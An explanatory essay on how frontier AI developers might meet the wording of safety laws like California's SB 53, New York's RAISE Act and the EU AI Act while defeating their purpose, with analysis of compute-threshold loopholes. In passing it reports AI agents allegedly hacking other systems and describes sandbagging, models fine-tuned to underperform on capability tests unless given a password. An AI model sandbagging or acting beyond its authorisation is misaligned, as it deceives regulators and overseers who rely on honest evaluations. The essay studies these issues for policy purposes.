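# How AI developers can meet the letter of safety rules and defeat their purpose

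## Meeting a rule's words while defeating its purpose

A website must get a European visitor's consent before putting advertising trackers on their computer. Suppose its banner shows a large "accept" button on the first screen, while refusing means opening the settings, then a list of advertising partners, then another screen with the switch. The site can produce a recorded click for every person it tracks, but some of those people clicked only because refusing took too long. Lawmakers wrote the consent rule to give them a real choice.

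Letter-of-the-law compliance is conduct that satisfies the words of a rule, on at least a plausible reading, while defeating the rule's purpose. It now matters for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest of them to publish safety rules for themselves and obey those rules. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. Firms have had such duties for longer in data protection and content moderation, so those fields offer a record for comparison.

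### Three conditions

To meet a rule's words, conduct has to fit a reading of the text that a competent lawyer could defend before a regulator. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes. Its articles require that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, but they don't limit the number of clicks it takes to refuse. A website whose cookie banner makes refusing take more clicks than accepting can therefore argue that it complies. That argument is weaker now that France's data protection authority has fined companies for making refusal harder than acceptance. Once courts and regulators have settled that a reading is wrong, a firm that still relies on it is breaking the rule.

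An observer must also be able to identify the rule's purpose, the outcome lawmakers adopted it to secure, from evidence rather than their own wishes. That evidence is usually the rule's text, the recitals (the statements of reasons that open an EU law), the legislative record and the author's stated reasons. The purpose of the GDPR's consent requirement is fairly easy to identify, since the recitals rule out consent from a person who has no genuine choice.

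SB 53's purpose is harder to identify. Its opening findings include "It is the intent of the Legislature to create more transparency", and Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, presented it as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies in a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. But another finding mentions both transparency and protection of the public. A developer that published an accurate account of weak safeguards would be transparent but do little to protect the public. Anyone who accuses a company of defeating SB 53's purpose therefore has to specify whether they mean transparency or public protection.

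The last condition is that the conduct defeats the rule's purpose rather than just serving it badly. This is judged against what the rule would have achieved if the firm had followed it in the ordinary way. A "refuse" button in a duller colour, next to "accept", may lead a few people not to refuse, but putting refusal behind three extra screens takes the choice away from most people in a hurry. The difference is one of degree, and only evidence about what people do can show when a design defeats the purpose.

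A firm can defeat a rule's purpose without bad intent. Its actions usually result from many people's work. A lawyer clears the wording, a designer copies a banner that performed well elsewhere, and a manager holds to a launch date, but none of them may have planned the result. Outsiders can read the rule and observe the outcome, whereas evidence of what people meant tends to come from leaks and lawsuits, if it comes at all. The visitor who lost the choice is also no better off because the designer meant well. The drawback of leaving intent out of the definition is that "defeating" sounds like an accusation, even though the label alone does not establish blame.

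Intent still matters when deciding blame. SB 53 exempts a misleading statement that a developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances, but it has no such exemption for failing to publish a document, report an incident or follow one's own safety framework. Intent also helps to separate creative compliance from symbolic compliance. In creative compliance, a firm arranges its affairs to meet or escape a rule's wording while avoiding its aim. Symbolic compliance consists of policies and offices that show obedience but have little effect on conduct, and it can develop without anyone planning it.

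### What the term leaves out

A company that misses a fixed deadline, or never publishes a document it owes, has plainly broken the rule. Some disputes involve both plain breach and compliance that defeats a rule's purpose. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over incidents in which its AI agents hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI broke a law against unfair and unlawful business practices by failing to stop the Hugging Face hack and by deceiving the public about it and similar incidents. This charge of breach is so far only an allegation. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If so, the company handed over documents but left investigators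 hardly better informed, which is closer to meeting a rule's words while defeating its purpose, although the state presents it as a way of thwarting the investigation.

Good-faith disagreement over ambiguous words can look much like evasion from outside. Under SB 53 a developer must publish a report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, and two honest engineers could disagree about whether a given update qualifies. A useful test is to ask what would happen if every developer adopted the company's reading. If the public would still get reports on the changes that alter a model's risks, the reading preserves the rule's purpose and the dispute is about wording. The reading defeats that purpose if developers could ship a much more dangerous model as a series of small updates and never report on it. It also counts in a company's favour if it announced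 its reading before it had a release to defend. SB 53 encourages this by requiring large developers to describe in their frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial.

Lawmakers sometimes deliberately let a company choose how to meet a rule. A large developer must send California a summary of its assessments of risk from its internal use of its own models, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. A company that picks six months is using discretion the legislature gave it. New York's lawmakers kept the clause but required a state office to agree to any other schedule, so a legislature that dislikes the discretion can narrow it. Using the discretion becomes letter-of-the-law compliance only in extreme cases where the choice makes the duty meaningless, as a summary every five years would if that schedule could count as reasonable.

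A rule may also be too weak to protect anyone, even if firms follow it willingly. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that, according to state officials, the Hugging Face hack of July 2026 fell below SB 53's threshold for reporting. That is unsurprising, because most kinds of "critical safety incident" require death, bodily injury or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The remaining kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside tests meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

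On the state's view, OpenAI owed no report under SB 53, so it did not evade a duty. The fault lies in the drafting, because the legislature wanted the authorities to hear promptly about emerging risks but chose a threshold that failed to ensure this here. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen the law after the incident. Wiener told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill, instead of vetoing it. A firm that split up or relabelled an incident to keep it under the threshold would be evading the law.

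The term fits a company that keeps the wording of a voluntary promise but quietly changes what it counts as satisfying it. It does not fit a company that replaces its safety policy with a weaker one and announces the change. That company may deserve criticism, and people who relied on the old promise may feel cheated, but they can compare the two texts.

### Frameworks, thresholds and system cards

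Most of these promises appear in frontier safety frameworks, documents that developers publish on how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable ("frontier") models. The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing a framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had done so by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second *International AI Safety Report* that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary in early 2026, though a few jurisdictions were starting to write parts of it into law.

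Most frameworks use an if-then rule. The developer names a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. It tests new models and promises to hold back any that cross the threshold until the safeguards are ready. A model crosses one of OpenAI's thresholds if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. The developer decides what is meaningful and what is sufficient. Of the twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine contain capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting a release, and all twelve provide for their own revision.

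Developers usually publish a system card, also called a model card, with each new model to report the tests, the risks they revealed and the safeguards. For most outsiders, the system card is the main evidence of whether the developer followed its own framework, and the developer writes both documents.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, turned much of this voluntary practice into legal duty. Its full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws. The Act covers any company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. The heavier duties fall on "large" developers, those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, passed $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must:

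- write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including its thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models internally; review it at least once a year; and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification;
- publish a transparency report before or at the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model, with summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement (a system card that contains all this is enough);
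- send the state's Office of Emergency Services the summaries of internal-use risk described above;
- report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it, and tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about its compliance with its own framework.

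The developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Other sections protect employees who work on these risks and report a danger or a violation.

A developer can be penalized for several kinds of violation, including failing to comply with its own framework. Only the state Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For the smallest company that counts as large, that maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

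### The other laws

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows California's SB 53 closely, often word for word. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles the listed topics, whereas SB 53 requires only that it "describes" how. The developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

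Illinois SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, a duty the other two states lack, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm MoFo. The engrossed bill, an earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, starts the audits in 2028. It bars financial ties between auditor and developer, forbids payment that depends on the result, and gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks and transparency. This is a compliance audit, an outside check of whether a firm has done what a rule or its own policy requires.

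The European Union's AI Act places duties directly on providers of general-purpose models. Providers whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, must evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which restricts how they set thresholds more than SB 53 does. Signatories must define risk tiers by what models can do, make the tiers measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached.

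The comparison cases come from two older EU laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online platforms moderate content. Platforms must give users reasons when they remove or restrict a post, and most must publish regular reports on their moderation. The largest, with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU, must also assess the risks their services create for society, act to reduce them and pay for an independent audit each year. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The GDPR covers personal data generally, and consent is one of several legal grounds for processing it. Consent must meet the definition given earlier and be given through a clear affirmative act, so silence or a pre-ticked box does not count. The firm must be able to prove that the person consented. Fines can reach 4 percent of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

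### A rule that the developer helps to write

In most safety regulation, a legislature or an agency sets the limit and firms look for leeway within it. California's SB 53 instead lists the topics a developer's framework must cover and leaves most of the content to the developer. The framework must describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", but the law sets no minimum threshold or minimum safeguard. The developer must then follow whatever it writes or face a penalty.

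One hypothetical company writes in its framework that before every release it will run a trial with novices in a biology laboratory and have an outside expert review the results. Another writes that it will carry out the evaluations it considers appropriate. If both skip the trial on their next model, the first has violated SB 53 and faces a penalty of up to $1 million. The second can argue that it complied with its framework, even though the public knows less about its model and is no better protected from it. A developer's lawyers can foresee this, so the law gives them a reason to prefer the second wording.

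The legislature had reasons to accept that risk. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, and a fixed list of tests would soon be outdated. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the approach as trusting developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check the claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

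Two provisions of SB 53 also discourage vague drafting. One bans misleading statements to the public about a company's framework or what it does under it. The other requires that the Act "be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", which gives a court a reason to reject a narrow reading that would leave the public uninformed. Neither specifies how detailed a framework must be, and Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

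## Theories of why firms comply on paper

A developer's lawyers have a reason to prefer a vague safety promise, because the company is less likely to break it. Researchers in tax, accounting and employment law have been explaining such conduct since the 1980s, and they disagree about how deliberate it is. Some describe lawyers who study a rule to escape it, while others describe managers who copy other firms and sincerely believe that this is compliance. A penalty for bad faith might deter the lawyers but would have little effect on the managers.

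### Lawyers who work on the rule

*When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) describes how creative compliance works, drawing on interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators and on earlier research with Christopher Whelan. Faced with a tax bill, some people pay willingly, some pay and complain, and some hide the money. Those who can afford the advice can instead have lawyers rearrange the legal form of their affairs so that the tax arguably does not apply. The treasury loses the money just as it does when people hide it, but the lawyers' clients can say that they obeyed the law.

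To get around a rule, a lawyer looks for something it does not mention, an exemption to fit into, or a precise threshold to stay just outside. British employers once avoided national insurance, a payroll contribution, by paying bonuses in shares. The government then extended the charge to payment in any commodity that traded on a recognised exchange. Employers switched to fine wine, which did not trade on such an exchange but which staff could still sell at once for cash.

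McBarnet and Whelan's best-known case is the "orphan subsidiary" of the 1980s. British company law made a parent company include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its own group accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, a company counted as a subsidiary if the parent owned more than half of its equity capital or controlled the composition of its board. A parent that wanted to borrow heavily without showing the debt could take these steps:

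1. Set up a new company with equal amounts of ordinary and preference shares.
2. Keep the ordinary shares and have its bank take the preference shares, so that the parent owned exactly half.
3. Appoint half the directors and let the bank appoint the other half, so that the parent did not control who sat on the board.
4. Give its own directors two votes for every one that the bank's directors had.

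The parent then controlled the board's decisions without meeting either part of the definition. In 1989, Parliament replaced the definition with a broader one based on actual control. Some companies responded by forming joint ventures in which two firms each held half and claimed that neither was in control, which kept the debts out of both firms' accounts.

Regulators had strong powers against such devices but hardly used them. From 1991 a review panel could insist that accounts give a "true and fair view" even where they met the detailed rules, yet by 2001 it had never used that power against creative compliance. McBarnet attributes this caution partly to the risks of going to court. A defeat would encourage imitators, and even a victory could backfire. In 1981 the authorities successfully prosecuted directors for including in their accounts a company they controlled in practice but had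 not fully acquired. Advisers later cited that case to argue that the law barred companies from including their orphan subsidiaries.

Compliance on paper depends both on loose wording and on people who treat the law as material they can shape to their purposes. In *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?* (2010), McBarnet argues that a main purpose of many products behind the 2008 banking crisis was to get round the rules on how much capital banks must hold. One banking lawyer described a routine in which traders ask clients what they need, work out a price and then ask "what legal hurdles are there?" The interviews are good evidence that some advisers thought this way, but they come from large firms with expensive lawyers and cannot show how common the attitude is elsewhere. They also don't settle whether these ways around the rules were lawful. Many stood only because nobody challenged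 them, so they fall in the area between avoidance and evasion that some scholars call avoision.

### Firms that copy each other, and courts that follow

Creative compliance works best against precise wording, but the sociologist Edelman's *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990) examines a vague law. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not require any particular policy or office. Employers were unsure what would satisfy it and wanted to look fair, so many set up grievance procedures, which resemble a small court inside the company. Edelman followed personnel practices in 52 organisations and found that the civil rights laws of the 1960s led these procedures to spread among employers of non-union staff.

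Personnel managers and lawyers then recommended the procedures as protection against lawsuits, until most large employers regarded them as normal. When employees sued, the employers' lawyers pointed to the procedures. Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger argued in *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999) that courts then accepted procedures that copied the form of the law, which gave other employers a further reason to adopt them. In 1998 the Supreme Court let employers use complaint procedures as part of a defence against some harassment claims. Edelman calls this process legal endogeneity, because the companies that a law is supposed to control end up defining what it means, without anyone having to plan it.

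Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students recorded whether the judge in each opinion had "deferred" to an employer's policy or procedure, which meant taking it as a sign that the employer had not discriminated, without checking whether it worked or despite evidence that it did not. In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), an employee who alleged harassment by her supervisor pointed out that company policy required her to report it first to that supervisor and gave no protection against retaliation. The court acknowledged both flaws but ruled for the employer, remarking that "any reasonable policy will do".

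Judges deferred to employers' compliance structures more often over time. Between 20 and 30 percent of trial court opinions showed deference during the 1970s and 1980s, and the share had passed 35 percent by 1999. In the appeal courts, it rose from nothing before 1980 to almost 30 percent by the mid-1990s. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, found that each structure to which a judge deferred without examining it was associated with a fall of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning even a partial victory. The fall was only slightly larger, about 70 percent, when the judge had examined a structure and found it adequate.

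Krieger and colleagues accept that they cannot tell from written opinions whether a judge had already decided for the employer and mentioned the policy only to justify the result. But the pattern held when they compared opinions by the same judge, and it was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. Political bias is therefore a poor explanation, though these findings don't show whether deference changed any particular verdict.

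Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiff lacked clout and when the judge had to rule on something unobservable, such as an employer's intent. This may be the most useful finding for AI, because whether a safeguard would stop a disaster that has not happened is at least as hard to observe. Regulators will also read developers' safety frameworks, often before any judge does. *Beyond Endogeneity* (2014) argues that firms and regulators together work out what an open-ended rule means, and that researchers should therefore study regulators too.

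### Rewards for looking well run

Under US federal sentencing guidelines adopted in 1991, a court sets a convicted company's fine by multiplying a base amount by between 0.05 and 4, depending on how much the company was to blame. A company with an "effective" compliance programme could cut its fine by up to 60 percent. The guidelines listed the minimum features of such a programme, including a code of conduct, staff training, monitoring, a channel for reporting violations and a senior person in charge.

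Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) argues that companies can easily copy these features, and that courts struggle to tell a working programme from an imitation after a crime. A company that profits from misconduct can therefore buy the features, carry on and pay less when it is caught. Honest companies have to buy them too, because a court may treat their absence as a fault. The guidelines, which one industry insider called "The Ethics Consultants Full Employment Act of 1991", also leave much of the work of deciding what "effective" means in practice to lawyers and consultants who sell compliance programmes.

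The evidence for this account is weaker than the argument. Krawiec reviewed research on ethics codes and found many studies that showed no significant relationship between the codes and employees' conduct. Studies that did find one often relied on hypothetical dilemmas or employees' self-reports. This gives good grounds to doubt that the codes work, but it does not establish that companies adopted them for show. Courts also reduced sentences less often than the theory might suggest, with only two organisations receiving a lower sentence for an effective compliance programme between 1994 and 2001. Yet in a 2000 survey of ethics officers, 53 percent said the sentencing guidelines had had a lot of influence on their organisation's commitment to ethics. Companies seem to have responded to the prospect of a lower sentence even though courts hardly ever granted one.

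The list of features illustrates Goodhart's law, which in its popular form holds that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. Before courts rewarded reporting channels, a company that had one was probably more serious about misconduct than one that didn't. Afterward, companies had reason to install one whether or not they were serious about misconduct, so outsiders could learn less from seeing it. The same could happen to the number of tests in an AI model's system card.

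### Checks on the system instead of the work

In *The Audit Society*, Power doubts that outside audits solve the problem. Audits spread rapidly in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, from company accounts to hospitals, teaching, technology and the environment. Politicians wanted public bodies and companies to account for themselves, but an auditor cannot watch every operation or sit through every lecture, and may not be able to judge the ones they see. Auditors therefore examine the organisation's own system of control, checking whether it has procedures, whether staff followed them and whether the records are complete. Organisations learn to produce such records, and the public takes a clean report as assurance about the work itself.

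Power describes two ways auditing can go wrong. An organisation may have a few staff deal with the auditors while everyone else works as before. Or the audit may change the work for the worse, as people give their time to whatever the auditor counts. The book interprets a trend across many fields and does not measure how often a clean audit hides bad work. But the risk it identifies applies to the yearly audits that Illinois will require. Auditors can confirm from the minutes that a safety committee met before a release, but they will find it much harder to tell whether the committee would have stopped a dangerous one.

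### A worked example

A simple numerical example shows how these problems interact with fines. Suppose a rule requires a firm to have a safety programme, and either real safeguards or paperwork would satisfy its text. The safeguards cost the firm 8 and prevent 20 of harm to other people. The paperwork costs 2 and prevents 1.

After subtracting costs, society gains 12 from the safeguards and loses 1 from the paperwork, so paperwork is worse than no programme at all. A firm that ignores harm to others compares only the costs, 8 for the safeguards and 2 for the paperwork, and picks the paperwork. Once the fine for failing to meet the text of the rule is large enough to stop the firm from ignoring the rule altogether, raising it from 10 to 1,000 has no effect, because paperwork avoids the fine at either level.

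Now add an inspector who tests whether the programme works. The inspector catches paperwork with probability *p*, and the firm then pays a fine *F*. On average, paperwork now costs the firm 2 + *pF*, while safeguards still cost 8. Safeguards are cheaper only if

2 + *pF* > 8, or *pF* > 6.

With a fine of 10, safeguards are cheaper than paperwork alone only if the inspector catches firms relying on paperwork more than 60 percent of the time. A fine of 20 lowers that threshold to 30 percent. With a fine of 5, paperwork alone is cheaper even if the inspector catches it every time.

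That last case could arise under SB 53. If real safeguards cost a developer $5 million more than paperwork, one fine at the law's $1 million cap would be less than the saving, even if the Attorney General were certain to win. The model also assumes the law treats ineffective paperwork as a violation. If it does not, the inspector can expose the firm but cannot fine it.

Inspectors also sometimes fail firms that have real safeguards. If they do so with probability *q*, safeguards cost the firm 8 + *qF*, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*F* > 6. With a fine of 20 and *q* at 0.1, *p* must exceed 0.4 instead of 0.3. If inspectors fail every firm, *p* and *q* both equal 1, and the fine gives firms no reason to pay for safeguards.

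The firm can also improve its paperwork. Suppose *F* is 20 and *p* is 0.4, so that ordinary paperwork costs 10 on average and the firm prefers safeguards at 8. If spending 1 more on better documents halves the chance of being caught, paperwork costs 3 + 4 = 7 and is again the cheaper option. British tax advisers did something similar. McBarnet reports that after judges struck down a scheme partly because it had no business purpose, advisers gave later schemes one and carefully recorded it in the minutes.

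The model leaves out reputation, the motives of staff, and uncertainty about what works. Concern for reputation could favour real safeguards if customers and investors can recognise them, but if they cannot, paperwork earns the same trust for less money. Engineers who care about safety may refuse to work on a sham, while managers may gain from cutting corners and leave the company to pay the fine, a conflict that Krawiec also notes. Uncertainty is the most serious omission for AI. The firm in the example knows that one programme prevents 20 of harm and the other prevents 1, but a developer choosing between two safety evaluations may have no idea which prevents more harm, and could in good faith choose one that prevents very little.

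### Paper that works, and people who break the letter

Sometimes a structure that a firm adopted for show begins to work. A compliance officer hired to reassure regulators may take the job seriously, and an employee can quote a written policy to a manager who wants to ignore it. SB 53 strengthens this effect by making a framework binding, whatever the developer's reasons for writing it.

Employment law offers some support for this more hopeful account. Krieger and colleagues cite research on agreements between employers and the US government that set goals and timetables for hiring and promoting women and minorities. These agreements increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and networking programmes had little effect. The obvious difference is that employers had to answer for specific results under the agreements, although a numerical target is also subject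 to Goodhart's law. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), which discusses a later book by Edelman, treats the conditions under which symbolic structures become effective as a question for further research. Effects may also take time to appear, so a researcher who studied a new compliance office only in its first year could dismiss it too early.

People sometimes do the opposite of creative compliance, breaking a rule while claiming to respect its purpose. Meers, Halliday and Tomlinson (2021), in *Creative Non-compliance*, studied people in the UK under the Covid-19 restrictions of 2020, using online focus groups and 47 interviews. Of the interviewees, 38 said they had broken the rules, and many argued that they had kept to the purpose. They worked out what a restriction was for and judged their own behaviour against that aim. One man compared the rules of cricket with the spirit of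 cricket, and gave the example of carrying a neighbour's shopping into her kitchen. Government appeals to "common sense" encouraged this kind of reasoning.

Meers and colleagues chose their participants for variety, so the figures do not represent the British public, and individuals at home differ greatly from an AI company. But a developer could easily reason in the same way. It might commit to a particular test in its framework, then run a newer one instead because its researchers have come to think it is better. The company has then broken its own rule but may have made the model safer. It could give the same explanation if it dropped the old test to save three weeks. In both cases the company gains from the exception and also decides whether it serves the rule's purpose, which is a good reason to hold the company to the written rule until it has publicly changed it.

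### What would count as evidence

Several of these accounts could explain the same document, so the useful evidence is whatever fits one of them better than the others.

| Account | What to expect among AI developers | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Creative compliance (McBarnet) | Firms adjust releases, company structures or definitions to a rule's wording, and adjust again when the wording changes | Conduct does not follow changes in wording |
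| Legal endogeneity (Edelman) | Frameworks become alike, and officials then accept them as proof of care without testing them | Officials test the safeguards and act against firms whose documents look normal |
| Cosmetic compliance (Krawiec) | Firms adopt the features that earn lighter treatment, with no fall in harmful conduct | Comparable firms with those features cause less harm |
| Audit as ritual (Power) | Audit results depend on records and say little about how safeguards perform in independent tests | Firms that pass audits also do better in those tests |
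| Paper that comes to work | Staff use written commitments to delay or change releases, more often as years pass | Commitments never alter a decision that managers want |
| Creative non-compliance (Meers and colleagues) | Firms admit departing from the text and can show that the substitute protects people as well | Departures save money or time and leave the risk higher |

Some observations fit more than one theory. Companies' frameworks may look alike because they copied one another to protect themselves from criticism, or because they learned the same good practice. It would help to know whether the evidence that a practice works came before the reward for adopting it. Internal documents and interviews could show what staff believed at the time, though people also make their reasons sound better afterwards.

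These theories cannot show how common compliance on paper is. Most of the scholars set out to explain failures, and a researcher who starts with companies that hid debt in orphan subsidiaries will not learn how many companies reported their debts honestly. The theories also cannot show that a particular developer is cheating, because an incentive to cheat is not evidence of cheating. The employment researchers could sample thousands of court opinions, but only about a dozen AI companies have published frameworks, and there have been too few severe incidents to compare accident rates between careful and careless firms.

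## Gaps in AI laws found by reading the text

A lawyer can look for loopholes in a statute before any company has used them. The lawyer reads the text as if advising a company that wanted to evade it, notes conduct it doesn't cover, and asks whether that conduct would defeat the statute's stated aims. This resembles red teaming in computer security, where a team attacks its own organisation's systems to find weak points.

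In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) searched the EU AI Act for opportunities for avoision, meaning arguably legal ways to escape its requirements. They included a manoeuvre only if it kept to the letter of the Act, ran against its intent and made economic sense for the firm. Firms have a financial reason to look for such manoeuvres. By one estimate they cite, compliance could add up to 17 percent to the cost of developing an affected system, and the highest fines reach 7 percent of worldwide revenue.

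### Scope, exemptions and categories

A firm could try to avoid the whole Act by arguing that its software isn't an AI system. The Act defines an AI system partly by its autonomy, so a lender might let software score each applicant and pay a clerk to make the formal decision. The lender could argue that the software only advises and has no autonomy. Yew and colleagues call the clerk a human "veneer" and point out that people rely too heavily on automated advice, so applicants would face much the same risk. The legal argument looks weak, though, because the Act's definition covers "varying levels of autonomy" and lists recommendations among an AI system's outputs.

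Other firms might claim the Act's open-source exemption, which lifts some duties from general-purpose models released under a free and open-source licence with public weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Lawmakers expected shared models to help research and competition. A company could claim the exemption but share very little in practice, for instance by releasing a model that runs only on hardware few others can afford. This is of little use to the companies with the most capable models, because the exemption excludes models with systemic risk.

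Those companies have more to gain from the third tier, landing in a category with lighter duties. Benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, are one way to decide whether a model poses systemic risk. A developer could report only the tests on which its model does badly, or train the model to underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 and Claude models so that a password in the prompt controlled how well they did on a test. They compare this to Volkswagen's "defeat devices", which cut a car's emissions only during tests. Volkswagen's conduct was illegal, and sandbagging would probably count as evasion too, but choosing flattering or unflattering tests from a long list is closer to avoision.

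Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of the AI Act, which no court had interpreted and firms were still working out how to obey, so they drew on older episodes. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, for example, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to alter plants in ways that fell outside the definition. This kind of analysis can show that a route round the law exists on a plausible reading, but not that any AI company took it, or that a company whose conduct fits the pattern did so on purpose.

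### Thresholds counted in training operations

Both the EU AI Act and SB 53 use the amount of computation spent on training a model to determine which developers have the heaviest duties. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and a developer knows the figure before anyone has tested the model. But the figure is only a proxy for danger, and engineers have several ways to make a model more capable with the same amount of training.

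*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines these techniques under the EU Act and a US executive order that set a threshold of 10^26 operations. A later order revoked the US one in January 2025 (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), but SB 53 uses the same number.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of data. It typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation of the original training, so regulators have little reason to track most of it. A company could, however, do a second large training run and call it fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original computation. They get there from a published scaling law, in which a model's error falls in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.15. They treat a 2 percent fall in error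 as the smallest that stands out from noise. Achieving it requires multiplying computation by

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

an increase of 14.4 percent, which they round up. They also cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with between 0.1 and 1 percent of the original computation, so their rule would miss some changes that matter.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and related ways of reusing models can cut the computation needed by up to a factor of ten, although one of their comparisons shows a saving of 60 percent. A developer could train a teacher above the threshold, keep it in-house and sell a student that falls below it. The EU Act's recitals count computation spent on generating synthetic training data, which would include what the teacher uses to write examples for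 the student. They do not mention the computation used to train the teacher.

Under SB 53, a company that trained such a teacher would already be a frontier developer, and if it were a large one, its framework would have to address the teacher's internal use. But it must publish a transparency report only when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A student trained with fewer than 10^26 operations might not count as a frontier model, so the company could release a model almost as capable as the teacher without publishing a report.

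Extra computation at run time is even harder to fit into these laws. A model can produce many attempts at a problem and pick the best, or work on it for longer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation on each answer can substitute for about 100 times as much training. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26, ten times the EU threshold. The EU Act does not appear to count computation at run time, and SB 53's definition counts only training and later modifications. The developer pays for the extra computation on every answer, so this is an expensive way to avoid regulation for a product with many users. The gains also level off sooner outside mathematics and coding.

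In the EU, passing 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and the Commission can also classify a model on other evidence. A distilled model that matches a regulated one could therefore still fall under the heavier duties if officials noticed it. California's bill would have given the Attorney General a similar power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, but amendments removed it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), which analysed the bill days before it passed. The state's Department of Technology will instead send the legislature recommended changes each year, starting in January 2027.

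### Two runs that add up

Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, then adds new parts and trains those with another 4 × 10^24. Each run is below the EU threshold of 10^25, but the total of 1.2 × 10^25 is above it.

The EU Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, and its recitals include the computation for everything meant to improve the model before release. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that both runs would probably count. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 support this, since they treat later development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a different company did the second run, the guidelines suggest that it would become a provider in its own right, because it would have used half of the original computation and the threshold is a third.

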